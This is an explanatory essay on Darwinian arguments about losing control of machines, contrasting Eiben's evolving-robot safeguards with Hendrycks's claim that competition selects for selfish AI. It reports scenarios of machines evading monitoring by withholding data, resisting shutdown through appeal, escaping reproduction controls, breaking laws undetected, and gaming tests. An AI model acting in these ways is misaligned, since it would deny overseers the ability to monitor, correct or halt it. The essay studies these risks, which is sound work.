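# Gusz Eiben on Robot Evolution and Dan Hendrycks on Natural Selection among AIs: Two Darwinian Arguments about Losing Control

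## How machines can evolve, and what has been built so far

A population evolves by natural selection when it changes because some variants leave more copies or successors than others. Biologists developed the idea to explain living things, but it doesn't depend on cells or DNA. For several decades, engineers have run evolution inside computers to design software, antennas and robots.

Two researchers have used evolutionary theory to warn about losing control of machines. Gusz Eiben, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, works on robots that reproduce and evolve. In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues argued that people can keep such machines in check mainly by controlling how they reproduce. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and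 between states puts AI systems under natural selection. He argued that this selection will favor selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

### What any evolving population needs

Hendrycks takes the requirements for evolution by natural selection from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. A population evolves this way when its members differ (variation), later members tend to resemble earlier ones (retention), and different variants propagate at different rates (differential fitness). "Fitness" here means only how much a variant propagates compared with others, so a fit variant need not be strong, useful or good.

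Retention requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, which can happen without reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which today resemble the earlier browsers that succeeded. Google's Chrome won users with features such as tabs and extensions, rivals imitated it, and Microsoft eventually built its own browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology.

The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one round to the next, puts numbers on this. Its selection term is:

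change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

"Cov" stands for covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies.

Suppose that 50 programs of type A each leave 1.2 copies in the next round on average, and 50 of type B leave one copy each. The next round then has 60 As and 50 Bs, so A's share rises from 50% to 60/110, or 54.5%. The equation gives the same answer if the trait is scored as 1 for A and 0 for B, which makes the average trait equal to A's share. Average fitness is 1.1. The covariance is the average of fitness times trait (0.6) minus the product of the two averages (1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55), which is 0.05. Dividing this by 1.1 gives 0.045, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. After ten rounds there are about 6.2 times as many As as at the start and the same number of Bs, so A's share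 is about 86%, whether or not anyone wants A to spread.

The example also shows why each of Lewontin's conditions is necessary. If all 100 programs were of type A, the covariance would be zero and the population's makeup would not change, however fast it grew. The same would be true of a mixed population if both types left equally many copies. Retention enters through a second term of the full equation, which covers differences between parents and their copies. That term is zero when copying is exact, but it would cancel the gain if copying were so inaccurate that an A's copies were as likely to be Bs as As.

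In an appendix, Hendrycks adds, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that the trait itself must be part of the reason for the extra copies. If the type A programs happened to be on a server that makes more backups, A would still spread, but not because of anything about A.

### Genotype, body and breeder

Robots can meet these requirements if their makers separate genotype from phenotype, as biology does. The genotype is the digital specification that a robot inherits, the counterpart of DNA, and the phenotype is the physical machine built from it. Eiben and colleagues explain that reproduction then takes two steps. First, software writes a new genotype, either by randomly changing the genotype of one parent (mutation) or by randomly mixing the genotypes of two (recombination). Second, a factory of some kind builds the robot that the new genotype specifies. For selection, the system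 measures how well each robot performs and gives the better ones a higher chance of becoming parents.

The first step is ordinary computing, but the second is the bottleneck because, when Eiben and his co-authors wrote, no 3D printer could produce a complete robot with a processor, battery, sensors and motors. Their workaround was to print the body parts, keep the other components in a store, and have industrial robot arms assemble everything.

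Evolving physical robots is slow, even where it works. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben (2021) roughly estimates that if a robot takes 12 hours to manufacture and a minute to test, one facility would need about 501 days to try 1,000 bodies. Trying 1,000 new control programs in one existing body would take less than a day. Eiben therefore wants every new robot to go through an "infancy" in which it learns to use its body before it may reproduce. New robots may well need this anyway, because random recombination can produce, say, a robot with a leg that its inherited control program cannot move.

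In artificial selection, people choose which variants to copy. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) describes livestock breeding as artificial selection combined with natural reproduction, in which the farmer picks the parents and the animals reproduce on their own. With robots, engineers also have to provide a way for them to reproduce.

Eiben sorts evolving robot systems by whether people take part in selection and whether they take part in reproduction. At one extreme is robot breeding. To get a robot for monitoring rain forests, engineers might set up a garden as a mock forest, steer the evolution of robots in it, and stop once they had a good design to manufacture. At the other extreme, robots on a distant planet would reproduce and undergo selection with no person involved. Conditions there would eliminate machines that could not function, and Eiben hopes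 that a built-in preference for mates that do their jobs well would keep the population useful. This process has no natural stopping point because its purpose is to keep adapting as conditions change.

The Price equation applies in the same way whether a covariance comes from a breeder's taste or from bad weather. Hendrycks also declines to use the distinction between artificial and natural selection in his main argument. He reasons that a company is hardly choosing freely when it picks the more competitive AI because its rivals would otherwise beat it, and on that view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection." He has a point about constrained choices, but the distinction still seems worth keeping because it separates cases where somebody could choose differently from cases where nobody could.

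### The hardware record

Researchers have long been able to evolve control programs for robots. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, reviewed experiments in which robots began with random genomes and moved erratically. After a few hundred generations of mutation and selective reproduction, they could orient themselves, escape predators and even cooperate, with neural networks of only a few dozen neurons. Progress in evolving robot bodies in the physical world has been much slower.

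The usual starting point is GOLEM, a project that Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack published in 2000. They evolved bodies and controllers together in simulation, then 3D-printed the results. According to the review *Toward Growing Robots*, people had to assemble the printed parts by hand, add the motors and program the robot. The robots had no sensors, and evolution ended before any of them were built.

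Molecubes, a system of robotic cubes from 2005 that Lipson also worked on, had the opposite problem. A robot made of these cubes could build a replica of itself out of more cubes, but it had no genotype, and the replica was identical to the original. As with the population of 100 type A programs, there was copying but no variation, so the robots could not evolve.

The Tadros were probably the first physical robots to evolve over generations. They were swimming robots, which the biologist John Long and colleagues used to test a hypothesis about early vertebrates. Eiben calls the project a landmark, but people built each generation by hand, which took days to weeks, so there were few generations.

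Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, automated much of that work. In their system, usually called the Cambridge system, a "mother robot" (a robotic arm) stacked and glued a handful of cubes into a small crawling machine. The system then measured how the machine moved and used the result to design the next batch. They built and tested 500 robots this way. Each genome was a list of building operations for the arm, so variation, inheritance and selection were all present, and the tests took place in the real world. But the system had nothing like a population of independent robots. The machines had no sensors, an external computer drove them, some needed human help during construction, and only one existed at a time.

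The Robot Baby Project of 2016 supplied some of what was missing by putting its robots in one physical space, where they could "meet and mate" and their offspring joined them. But these robots also lacked sensors, and the project was a proof of concept for reproduction that did not run evolution over many generations.

The most ambitious attempt is the Autonomous Robot Evolution project (ARE), a collaboration of four British and Dutch universities in which Eiben took part. Its fabricator, first presented in 2019, builds a robot from a genotype without human help. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. A 3D printer makes a plastic skeleton. A robot arm clips in a "head" containing the processor and battery, lifts the skeleton off the printer, attaches wheels, sensors or jointed limbs, and plugs in their cables. The finished robot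 receives its control program wirelessly.

The same paper is, in its own words, "not a presentation of a successful system." The power supply could support at most four limbs for locomotion, with no more than two joints in a chain. The printer had little room at floor level, and the software put a ring of plastic around every head so that there would always be somewhere to attach parts. Together, these constraints produced many flat, ring-shaped robots.

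Many genotypes also specified machines that nobody could build. When the software discarded them, whole family lines ended and diversity fell. When it repaired the designs instead, a small genetic change might have no effect on the body or a very large one. In Lewontin's terms, discarding designs reduced variation and repairing them weakened retention. These effects seem a more fundamental problem than slow printing.

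A faster printer would not solve this problem, because a genotype can specify more than the hardware can support.

### The 2021 forecast and the state of the field in late 2026

In November 2021, Eiben and colleagues wrote that the first "(semi-)autonomously reproducing and evolving robots" were likely to arrive within a decade. A few months earlier, Eiben had expected that within five to ten years a working fabricator, a training facility for newborn robots and a test ground would be joined into one system.

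How bold the first forecast is depends on how strictly "semi-" is read. On a loose reading, the Cambridge system had already fulfilled it in 2015. Eiben must have meant more, since he wrote in 2021 that full real-world robot evolution "has never been realized." His 2012 paper with Kernbach and Haasdijk gives a stricter standard: physical individuals, real birth and death, selection at least partly by the environment, and robots that "decide" when and with whom to mate. In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, Nitschke and Eiben judged that real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve as of 2022, and named 3D printing as the main obstacle.

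Work published in 2025 and 2026, about halfway to the deadline, does not meet the stricter standard either. Large evolutionary searches still rely on simulation. In *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots* (2026), each generation has 200 robots, and each new robot is a mutated copy of one parent, the best performer in a group of 20. The researchers limited body size so that the robots could feasibly be built. Each run with learning lasted 166 generations, or about 33,000 robots. At Eiben's figure of 12 hours per robot, a single factory would need about 45 years to build that many.

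Some designs have been built as physical robots. *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) presents machines made of identical motorized legs, each with its own battery and processor. The team at Northwestern University searched for good body plans in simulation, built three of them, and ran the robots outdoors over grass, gravel, sand and mud. In a Northwestern press release, *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026), Sam Kriegman, who led the work, called them the first robots "to set foot outdoors after evolving inside of a computer" and described the search as mutation and selection.

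The research paper instead describes the search as Bayesian optimization, a method that uses the results so far to estimate which design is worth testing next. This method needs no parents or offspring, so "evolved" is a loose word for these robots. Yu and colleagues also state that the robots cannot yet take on new modules by themselves or make copies of themselves.

Physical copying has advanced separately, and Lipson was again involved. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a module with two motorized joints and magnets at its ends. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal." An assembled robot crawls to loose modules one after another and picks them up magnetically. The new modules fold into a second body of the same shape, which breaks away and can move independently. The parent keeps all its original parts.

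This is closer to an animal having young than anything the ARE fabricator does, but a person steers the parent throughout and judges by eye whether each module has attached. The offspring is a structural copy and inherits no specification that could mutate. Zhang and colleagues report one success for each body type and have not tested whether an offspring can itself reproduce.

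## Eiben's view: control robots by controlling their reproduction

Eiben argued in 2021 that engineers should avoid all "distributed reproduction," meaning any system in which robots can make offspring wherever they are. He specifically included new robots that assemble themselves from autonomous components, which would rule out evolving robots that reproduce like the budding modules. He does want robots to evolve, but he wants all the new bodies built in a single facility that people control.

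### Why evolve robots at all

Engineers can design a good robot for a warehouse because they know what warehouses are like. Designing one for a rain forest is much harder, because it isn't clear whether the robot should have wheels or legs, or whether it should be small enough to slip through gaps in the vegetation or heavy enough to crush whatever is in its way. Eiben thinks evolution suits problems like this and can keep adjusting the machines when conditions change. Eiben and colleagues say this would be useful in mines, in nuclear power plants and on other planets.

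The ARE project, which built the robot fabricator, aimed to produce robots that could clean up nuclear plants. In an interview with Emil Rijcken, Eiben said of the project, "Typical for such visionary projects is that we will not make it," though he expected to learn a lot anyway.

His other reason is scientific. Biologists have only one case of evolution to study, life on Earth, and they have little control over it. With robots, researchers could repeat an experiment and record every sensor reading, signal and battery level. Eiben described one such experiment to Rijcken, run in simulation. His team made 25 bodies and 25 control programs, designed so that any program could run any body, and tested all 625 combinations, which nobody could do with animals. Performance varied less among robots that shared a body than among robots that shared a program, so in that system the body mattered more.

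### Second-order engineering

Eiben wrote the 2021 ethics paper with the ecologist Jacintha Ellers and the philosophers Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm. They start from what they call second-order engineering, in which people design an evolutionary process that produces the robots' designs, instead of designing the robots themselves as in ordinary engineering. Eiben explained to Rijcken that the engineers still specify the genetic language, how genotypes mutate and mix, the measure of good performance and the conditions for reproduction. But they don't decide what any particular robot will look like or do.

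Eiben and colleagues give two reasons why this weakens control. One is that evolution produces many failures for each success. These failures are harmless in simulation, but in hardware each one is a physical machine with a more or less arbitrary design, and the more such machines are built, the greater the chance that one behaves dangerously.

The other reason is that evolution is hard to predict. Large changes often happen when an existing feature takes on a new function, as feathers probably did when animals began to fly with them. Engineers who know exactly how the robots' genotypes mutate may still have no idea what the robots will be able to do after many generations.

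### Locusts, car tires and benevolent parents

The four authors distinguish three risks, which they connect with reproduction, selection and what they call emergent evolution.

Multiplication risk is the danger of uncontrolled population growth. Each robot might be harmless, but a large number could use up a region's space, energy or raw materials. The authors compare this to a plague of locusts, which can strip the crops from a vast area and cause a famine.

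Maladaptation risk comes from selecting robots for a task. Selection favors whatever gets the task done, regardless of side effects, so robots might take houses apart for the stones or cut up car tires for the rubber. In the most extreme case, they might hurt people who got in their way. The name is a little confusing, because a robot that cuts up tires may be very well adapted to collecting rubber and maladapted only from the car owners' point of view.

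Domination risk is the possibility that robots become the leading "species" because they are intellectually or physically superior to people, or more emotionally stable. This could happen without violence. The robots might be benevolent and arrange people's lives for them, as a parent who foresees dangers decides where a child may go. The harm would be a loss of human autonomy. Eiben and colleagues explain the least about how this risk would arise, suggesting only that it would emerge from the robots' abilities and not from selection for dominance.

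Domination seems to require very capable robots, but the other two risks do not. The authors contrast their concern with the debate about superintelligence, which many people in 2021 thought either implausible or too remote to worry about. They argue that evolving robots could do significant harm with only an animal's intelligence, because they have bodies and could act together. Colonies of ants and wasps accomplish things that no single insect could. Eiben may well have been thinking of fairly modest robots. In an interview for a Dutch magazine, he reportedly said that robot babies might never get beyond the level of a squirrel or a dog (Geluk, 2017, *Robotbaby trapt de industriële evolutie af*).

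The claim about animal-level intelligence is plausible, but the locust comparison only works if robots can multiply as locusts do. Locusts find everything they need to reproduce in the fields they eat, but a robot that needs a factory-made processor and motors cannot reproduce from raw materials alone. So the case for serious harm from unintelligent robots depends heavily on how they reproduce, which is also where Eiben thinks people should intervene.

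### The reproduction center

Eiben had held this view since at least 2012, when he and his colleagues warned of "runaway evolution" in their paper on embodied evolution. They meant uncontrolled population growth, possibly accompanied by new and unwanted features. They considered keeping all experiments in sealed facilities, as biologists do with dangerous germs, but this would defeat the purpose of robots meant to work in the outside world, so for those they wanted a kill switch. They also worried that the robots would evolve a way around the switch, which they called the "Jurassic Park problem." In 2017 Eiben told Geluk that robots that could lay eggs or become pregnant in the wild would be too dangerous, and that his robots would never be able to build or alter their own birth clinics.

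The center would take advantage of the gap between genotype and phenotype. Two robots could "mate" anywhere, but the result would be only a file until the center built a body from it. Eiben and colleagues say people could then keep count of the robots, limit how many the center makes per day, test new ones before releasing them, and shut the center down to halt evolution.

An example with invented figures shows how much the limit matters. Suppose that ten robots can reproduce on their own and that their population doubles every month. After a year there are 10 × 2¹² = 40,960 robots. If instead only a center can make robots, and it adds ten a day to the same initial ten, there are 3,660 after a year. The center's population is larger for the first seven months, but after two years it is 7,310, while the doubling population is about 168 million. At Eiben's estimate of 12 hours to manufacture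 a robot, making ten a day would take five fabricators running around the clock.

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben give a similar calculation for a proposed self-replicating machine on the Moon. If each machine makes two more per generation, there are about two million after 13 generations. Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, wants such machines because this growth could produce a great deal of lunar infrastructure cheaply. He and Eiben acknowledge that the same growth makes the machines dangerous.

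However, limiting the number of robots does not stop natural selection. The Price equation describes shares of a population, and one type of robot can take a growing share of ten places a day just as it can in a population that doubles. The center is therefore most effective against multiplication, while its effect on maladaptation depends on how good its tests are. Closing the center would also leave every existing robot running. Eiben accepts this, and told Rijcken that the robots might not drop "dead" immediately but would at least have no more offspring.

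Eiben and colleagues propose two further safeguards, both taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One is a prediction system, or "crystal ball," that would simulate the robots' future evolution so that people could intervene early. They concede that nobody can yet model robot evolution in the real world well enough, and that there may be fundamental limits to doing so, but reply that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being right in every detail. This is fair, but weather forecasters can check their models every day against kinds of weather that recur, while a model of evolving robots would have to predict kinds of robots that have never existed.

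The other safeguard is value loading, which means giving robots goals that are safe for people. For example, engineers might make robots without the goal of reproducing independently, so they would have no reason to "revolt" against the center.

### How evolving robots might escape control

Evolving robots change, so a safety measure that works on one generation may fail on a later one. This is less of a problem with cars, which stay more or less as the factory made them, so that a measure that works on one car will work on the next. Eiben and colleagues compare the situation to an arms race between species, in which people would have to keep adjusting their controls to stay ahead. They then describe several ways robots might get around the safeguards.

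The most dramatic possibility is that robots find a way to reproduce outside the center. The authors think this very unlikely. As an extra precaution, they suggest making reproduction require some ingredient and controlling its supply.

Ellery and Eiben had worked this out for the Moon, where sodium and chlorine are scarce. Their machines would need salt from Earth to make, among other things, some of the magnets in their motors, so people could stop further replication by withholding it. A second switch, on the Moon, would cut off metals such as tungsten and nickel, which the machines would get from asteroid material near the lunar south pole. These measures depend a lot on local conditions, and Ellery and Eiben note that the salt switch would not work on Mars. They also note that central supply points would become bottlenecks as the number of machines grew.

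They also propose the more drastic measure of protecting the machines' genetic code with error correction, so that every copy is exact. Without variation, the machines could multiply but not evolve. That may be fine for Ellery's purpose of building things on the Moon, but it doesn't help Eiben if he wants robots that adapt to an unfamiliar planet.

Eiben and colleagues consider it more realistic that robots would stop sharing their operating data and so avoid monitoring. They don't explain how this would evolve, but selection could produce it without any robot intending to hide anything. If inspectors remove robots whose data look suspicious, a robot that transmits less is more likely to stay in the population, and its descendants will tend to transmit less too. As a partial solution, Eiben and colleagues propose a mandatory data recorder, like the flight recorder in an airplane.

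Value loading has its own problem, because the values engineers put into the first robots can mutate like anything else. A population that starts with no inclination to reproduce independently could acquire one many generations later. The authors therefore want to combine fixed values with features that can change, and to screen every newborn robot before it leaves the center. They say this would take new technology.

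The last escape route is through people's emotional response to machines that seem alive. Robots could evolve features that exploit this response, such as big eyes, appealing sounds or a certain way of moving. People might give a lovable robot extra energy, let it reproduce, or be unable to bring themselves to switch it off or use the kill switch on its whole "species."

Eiben and colleagues offer no specific remedy here, and the center could make the problem worse. If people decide which robots reproduce, pleasing those people becomes one of the best ways for a robot to leave offspring, much as it has for dogs. An automatic rule for choosing parents would reduce this pressure, but it would also take people out of decisions the center was supposed to let them make.

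### Who is responsible, and may they use the switch?

A responsibility gap exists when something poses a serious risk and it isn't obvious whom to hold responsible. Evolving robots could easily create one. People write the rules for mutation and recombination, but it is unclear how much they are to blame for what those rules produce several generations later.

To deal with this, the four authors adopt a "track-and-trace" test from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Tracking means the system behaves in line with human interests. Tracing means its behavior leads back to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally. The authors add that people should be able to monitor the process as it unfolds, as they can with a parcel.

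They think that the reproduction center and good predictions would largely ensure tracking, but nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough for tracing. Their own test therefore implies that people would not currently have meaningful control over such a system, even with a center. They do see one advantage over biology, since engineers can keep a complete family tree, inspect each new genotype, and delete any that fail a safety test before a robot is built.

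The paper ends by asking whether evolved robots might need protection from people. Such robots would reproduce, and they would be products of evolution as well as human design. People might come to see them as a form of life and feel obligations to them, as many do toward whales or dogs. It would then be unclear whether shutting them down was more like switching off a machine or killing something.

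Eiben and colleagues don't answer it, but they recognize that such feelings could restrict the use of the controls they have just proposed. Closing the center would not destroy any robot, but it would end the population once the existing machines wore out, and they are concerned here with the population as a whole.

### A more relaxed view from the same project

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Lab and one of Eiben's colleagues on ARE, sounded less worried in Digital Trends' *Evolving, self-replicating robots are here* (April 2021), published some months before the ethics paper. He described a future mission that would land fabricators on another planet with a stock of electronics, sensors and motors. He said such a system "cannot run away" because the stock is finite and the parts and fabricators will all eventually fail.

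Fumiya Iida, who worked on the Cambridge "mother robot," expressed a similar view in the University of Cambridge's *How we built a robot that can evolve*. He asked whether evolving robots were too dangerous and answered, "We believe not." The robots his system built were too simple to become mothers themselves, but he saw no reason why later ones couldn't.

Winfield and Eiben disagree less than it seems. Winfield also prefers central hardware, because "it's easy to kill the process," and he told Digital Trends that accidentally creating von Neumann replicators would be "a very bad idea." These are machines that can make copies of themselves which can also self-copy, an idea the mathematician John von Neumann proposed in the 1940s. The two men seem to agree on what to avoid, but Winfield thinks the shortage of parts already rules it out for a system like ARE.

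He is probably right about ARE, whose fabricator cannot make a motor or a processor. But his argument fails as soon as robots can make those parts from local materials, and some people are working toward that. Ellery's lunar machines would use mostly lunar resources, and Eiben's own sketch of robots on another planet allows for a fabricator that turns soil and atmospheric gases into raw material for its printer. In those cases, safety would depend on deliberate restrictions like those Eiben proposes.

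Members of the project also differed about timing. Eiben and his co-authors expected "(semi-)autonomously" evolving robots within ten years. Matt Hale, who was building the fabricator, told Digital Trends that a fully autonomous system evolving robots for a real task was "several decades away." Hale was describing a more demanding milestone, but his estimate suggests there is more time to prepare.

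### What Eiben has said since

Eiben has continued to work on evolving robots. He and Winfield co-wrote an editorial with Tyrrell, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous (re)production, learning and bio-inspired robotics workshop*, about designing and producing robots without human intervention. He seems to have said little new about safety since 2021, and he has said very little about AI risk in general.

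Eiben addresses whether robots will take over most clearly in VU Amsterdam's *Are the robots taking over?*, an undated article from after ChatGPT became well known. He says no. "Intelligence alone is not dangerous," he argues, and robots lack the self-awareness and drive to preserve themselves that humans have. But in the same article he calls the risk of uncontrolled robot reproduction "real" and presents the single birth clinic as his way of preventing a takeover.

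Eiben's view of intelligence may explain why he has concentrated on the dangers of robots. According to VU Amsterdam's *Guszti Eiben in Volkskrant* (2024), he believes that truly intelligent AI needs a body and has to evolve, so he disagrees with people who expect chatbots and their successors to surpass humans at everything.

The remark about self-preservation is harder to reconcile with Eiben's own work, though it may well be true of the robots in his lab today. If robots reproduce over a long working life, those that avoid damage and keep their batteries charged will tend to have more offspring, so selection should favor something like self-preservation even if no engineer designs it in. In his 2021 description of a robot's life cycle, Eiben wrote that an adult robot "tries to survive, performs its tasks, and reproduces."

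He was less reassuring with Rijcken, saying that second-order engineering has "very significant risks" that developers must address from the beginning. Rijcken also asked whether evolution could produce moral behavior. Eiben replied that people must learn to keep evolutionary processes within ethical limits without disabling them, but that he had "no answer" as to how.

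## Hendrycks's view: competition selects for selfish AI

Somebody has to build a robot's offspring, which is why Eiben wants people to control the building. Software has no such bottleneck. A company can copy an AI system in seconds and adapt it for a new customer, and its rivals can imitate whatever sells. In his 2023 paper, Hendrycks examines the consequences of this copying and imitation.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies in intense competition will neglect safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. If both premises are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Careful developers could still build unselfish AIs, but he expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

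Hendrycks contrasts this with an older picture of AI risk, in which a training flaw gives one very powerful system a strange goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and the system takes over the world to pursue it. He thinks a paperclip maximizer would do badly against competitors without that goal. In his scenario, people gradually hand over control to many AIs because doing so is profitable, and none of the AIs needs to intend harm.

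### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks first has to show that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions. Variation is the easiest, since armies, companies and private users want different things from AI and will keep many kinds of it in use. Retention is less obvious, but even when developers train a new model from scratch, as they often do, they reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked last time. AIs may also imitate one another or design their successors, and Hendrycks counts all of this as retention. The AI population could change beyond recognition within a year and still meet this condition, if each step along the way was small enough.

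For differential fitness, he lists traits that might help an AI spread, such as being useful, merely seeming useful, or being hard to switch off. A company that has to drop one of two AIs will probably keep the one that has become entangled in its daily operations.

In his clearest example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can and has some extra options. The two may behave identically most of the time, but when an undetected crime would be profitable, the second does better, and other companies will tend to copy it.

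The size of this advantage depends on enforcement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a violation earns $1 million and the fine is $10 million. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is $500,000 and the violation is profitable. At 20%, the expected fine rises to $2 million, and a shrewd agent would obey the law. Strict enforcement would therefore remove the agent's advantage without removing the trait. Hendrycks similarly argues that human aggression has survived thousands of generations of punishment partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught.

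Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly. He counts a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder as selfish in terms of the genetic information it carries, even though it looks altruistic, because it saves relatives with the same genes. By the same reasoning, he usually describes an AI that helps other AIs but not humans as selfish. His examples also include an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, and one so charming that its users would protest if anyone deleted it, though neither has to want anything to count as selfish.

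### Why cooperation might leave people out

Hendrycks acknowledges that evolution has also produced a good deal of cooperation. Vampire bats, for instance, feed hungry members of their group. But he argues that the mechanisms behind such behavior would mostly work among AIs and exclude humans.

Reciprocity means helping those who can return the favor, either directly or by improving one's reputation. It works only as long as both sides have something to offer. Hendrycks compares future humans to ravens, which people rarely cooperate with because ravens offer them little in return. His argument applies to AIs far more capable than people at nearly everything. Today people have a great deal to offer, because they own the data centers and decide which models to run.

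Kin selection favors helping relatives. The usual formula, Hamilton's rule, is that selection favors a costly act of help when

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper

An animal might give up one offspring so that its sibling can have three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the left side of the inequality is 1.5 and the right side is 1, and selection favors the sacrifice. If relatedness is zero, selection does not favor the sacrifice, however large the benefit. Hendrycks's paper states the inequality backwards, but correcting it does not change his conclusion. Humans and AIs share almost no inherited information, so kin selection does not favor AIs that help people.

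Group selection works when groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. Hendrycks thinks AIs would do better in groups without humans once humans contribute nothing. He also points out that chimpanzees are kind to their own troop and vicious to other troops.

It is less clear that all AIs would cooperate with each other. Copies of one model are about as closely related as possible, but models from rival companies may have much less in common. Hendrycks notes in his appendix that an agent may do better by competing with agents whose information differs from its own than by colluding with them. This weakens the case that AIs would unite against people, though people might not be any safer if AIs competed with each other.

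### What Hendrycks would do about it

Hendrycks proposes several safeguards and expects each to have flaws. Developers could train AIs with better objectives, for example by having an AI simulate a "moral parliament" in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain and vote. But training on behavior may only teach an AI to pass tests, as Volkswagen's software did by cutting emissions when it detected an emissions test. He therefore also wants internal constraints, such as an "artificial conscience" that blocks unacceptable actions, and tools that inspect a neural network for signs of deception.

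Other safeguards would apply to whole populations of AIs. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation. A group of cooperating AIs could also restrain any that defect, an arrangement Hendrycks calls an AI "Leviathan." It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the cooperating AIs turned against people.

He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread. Finally, he urges companies and countries to cooperate "to extinguish competitive pressures." This proposal fits his argument best, because he blames competition for the other problems, but it is probably also the hardest to achieve.

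### Wolves or spaniels?

The main objection is that selection need not produce selfishness, since it made dogs out of wolves. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this.

Their reason is that the conditions are only a minimum. Following Godfrey-Smith, they hold that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the most typical Darwinian cases, organisms inherit traits from one or two parents and differ from them by small, random changes. AI engineers make large changes on purpose and borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, the people who do the selecting can foresee some of the results.

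Boudry and Friederich think the closest parallel is domestication, in which people control reproduction. Dog breeders have favored meekness and obedience for many generations, often killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many puppies they have, so all three conditions hold, yet they are hardly ruthless. AI companies are in a similar position to breeders. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, which did not emerge from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

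On this view, Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal definition to show that AIs will evolve, then predicts their character from what blind selection has done to wild animals. The criticism seems fair, though limited, because Lewontin's conditions alone aren't enough to predict which traits will win.

Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army might breed AIs to be lethal, as some breeders have done with fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "went feral," copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection could well produce selfish and dominant machines.

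Hendrycks had already answered part of this by arguing that competing companies have little choice but to select for competitiveness. A company that rejects selfish AIs may end up with weaker products, and another company can build the selfish version. Systems also become difficult to withdraw once customers depend on them. He adds that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must show either that it won't happen or that it will be weak. He says it would be weak only if AIs adapted slowly, came in few varieties and faced little competition.

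This last demand misses the objection, because Boudry and Friederich can accept that competition is fierce and still question what it rewards. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of their argument, points out that companies rush to fix a chatbot that encourages suicide, because customers want safe products. Competition should favor safety when buyers can see the harm and suffer it themselves, but much less when the harm is hidden or falls on someone else, as in the example of the agent that avoids getting caught.

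Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it was already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This works against stories about scheming AIs, but selection can preserve hidden harm without any intent to deceive. AIs would persist if inspectors missed their bad behavior, just like robots that stopped sharing suspicious data. Boudry and Friederich reply that such traits would have to build up over many generations without the designers responding, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect this. Their demand for evidence is reasonable, though the designers can only respond to what they detect.

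Some of the disagreement is about words. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that selection makes AIs flatter and submit to their users instead of trying to control them. But Hendrycks also predicts sycophantic AIs, and he could call flattery selfish because it helps an AI spread. To Boudry and Friederich, that is like saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people by giving it floppy ears. The claim isn't false, but it adds nothing to the explanation that breeders liked floppy ears.

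Flattery can do serious harm under either name. The same paper mentions people who became psychotic or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their delusions. But flattery is weak evidence that competition will produce AIs that seek power or resist being switched off, which Hendrycks's argument about losing control requires.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. The two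 kinds of scenario correspond closely to domestication and going feral.

Boudry discusses their examples in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In Tierra, a digital world, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, which nobody had planned. In the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, AI coding agents write new versions of themselves, and the versions that do well on programming tests get to produce more. Müller and his co-authors think it is moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the tests and therefore still act as breeders. He is right about the selection, but unlike dogs bred by people, the agents generate the variation themselves.

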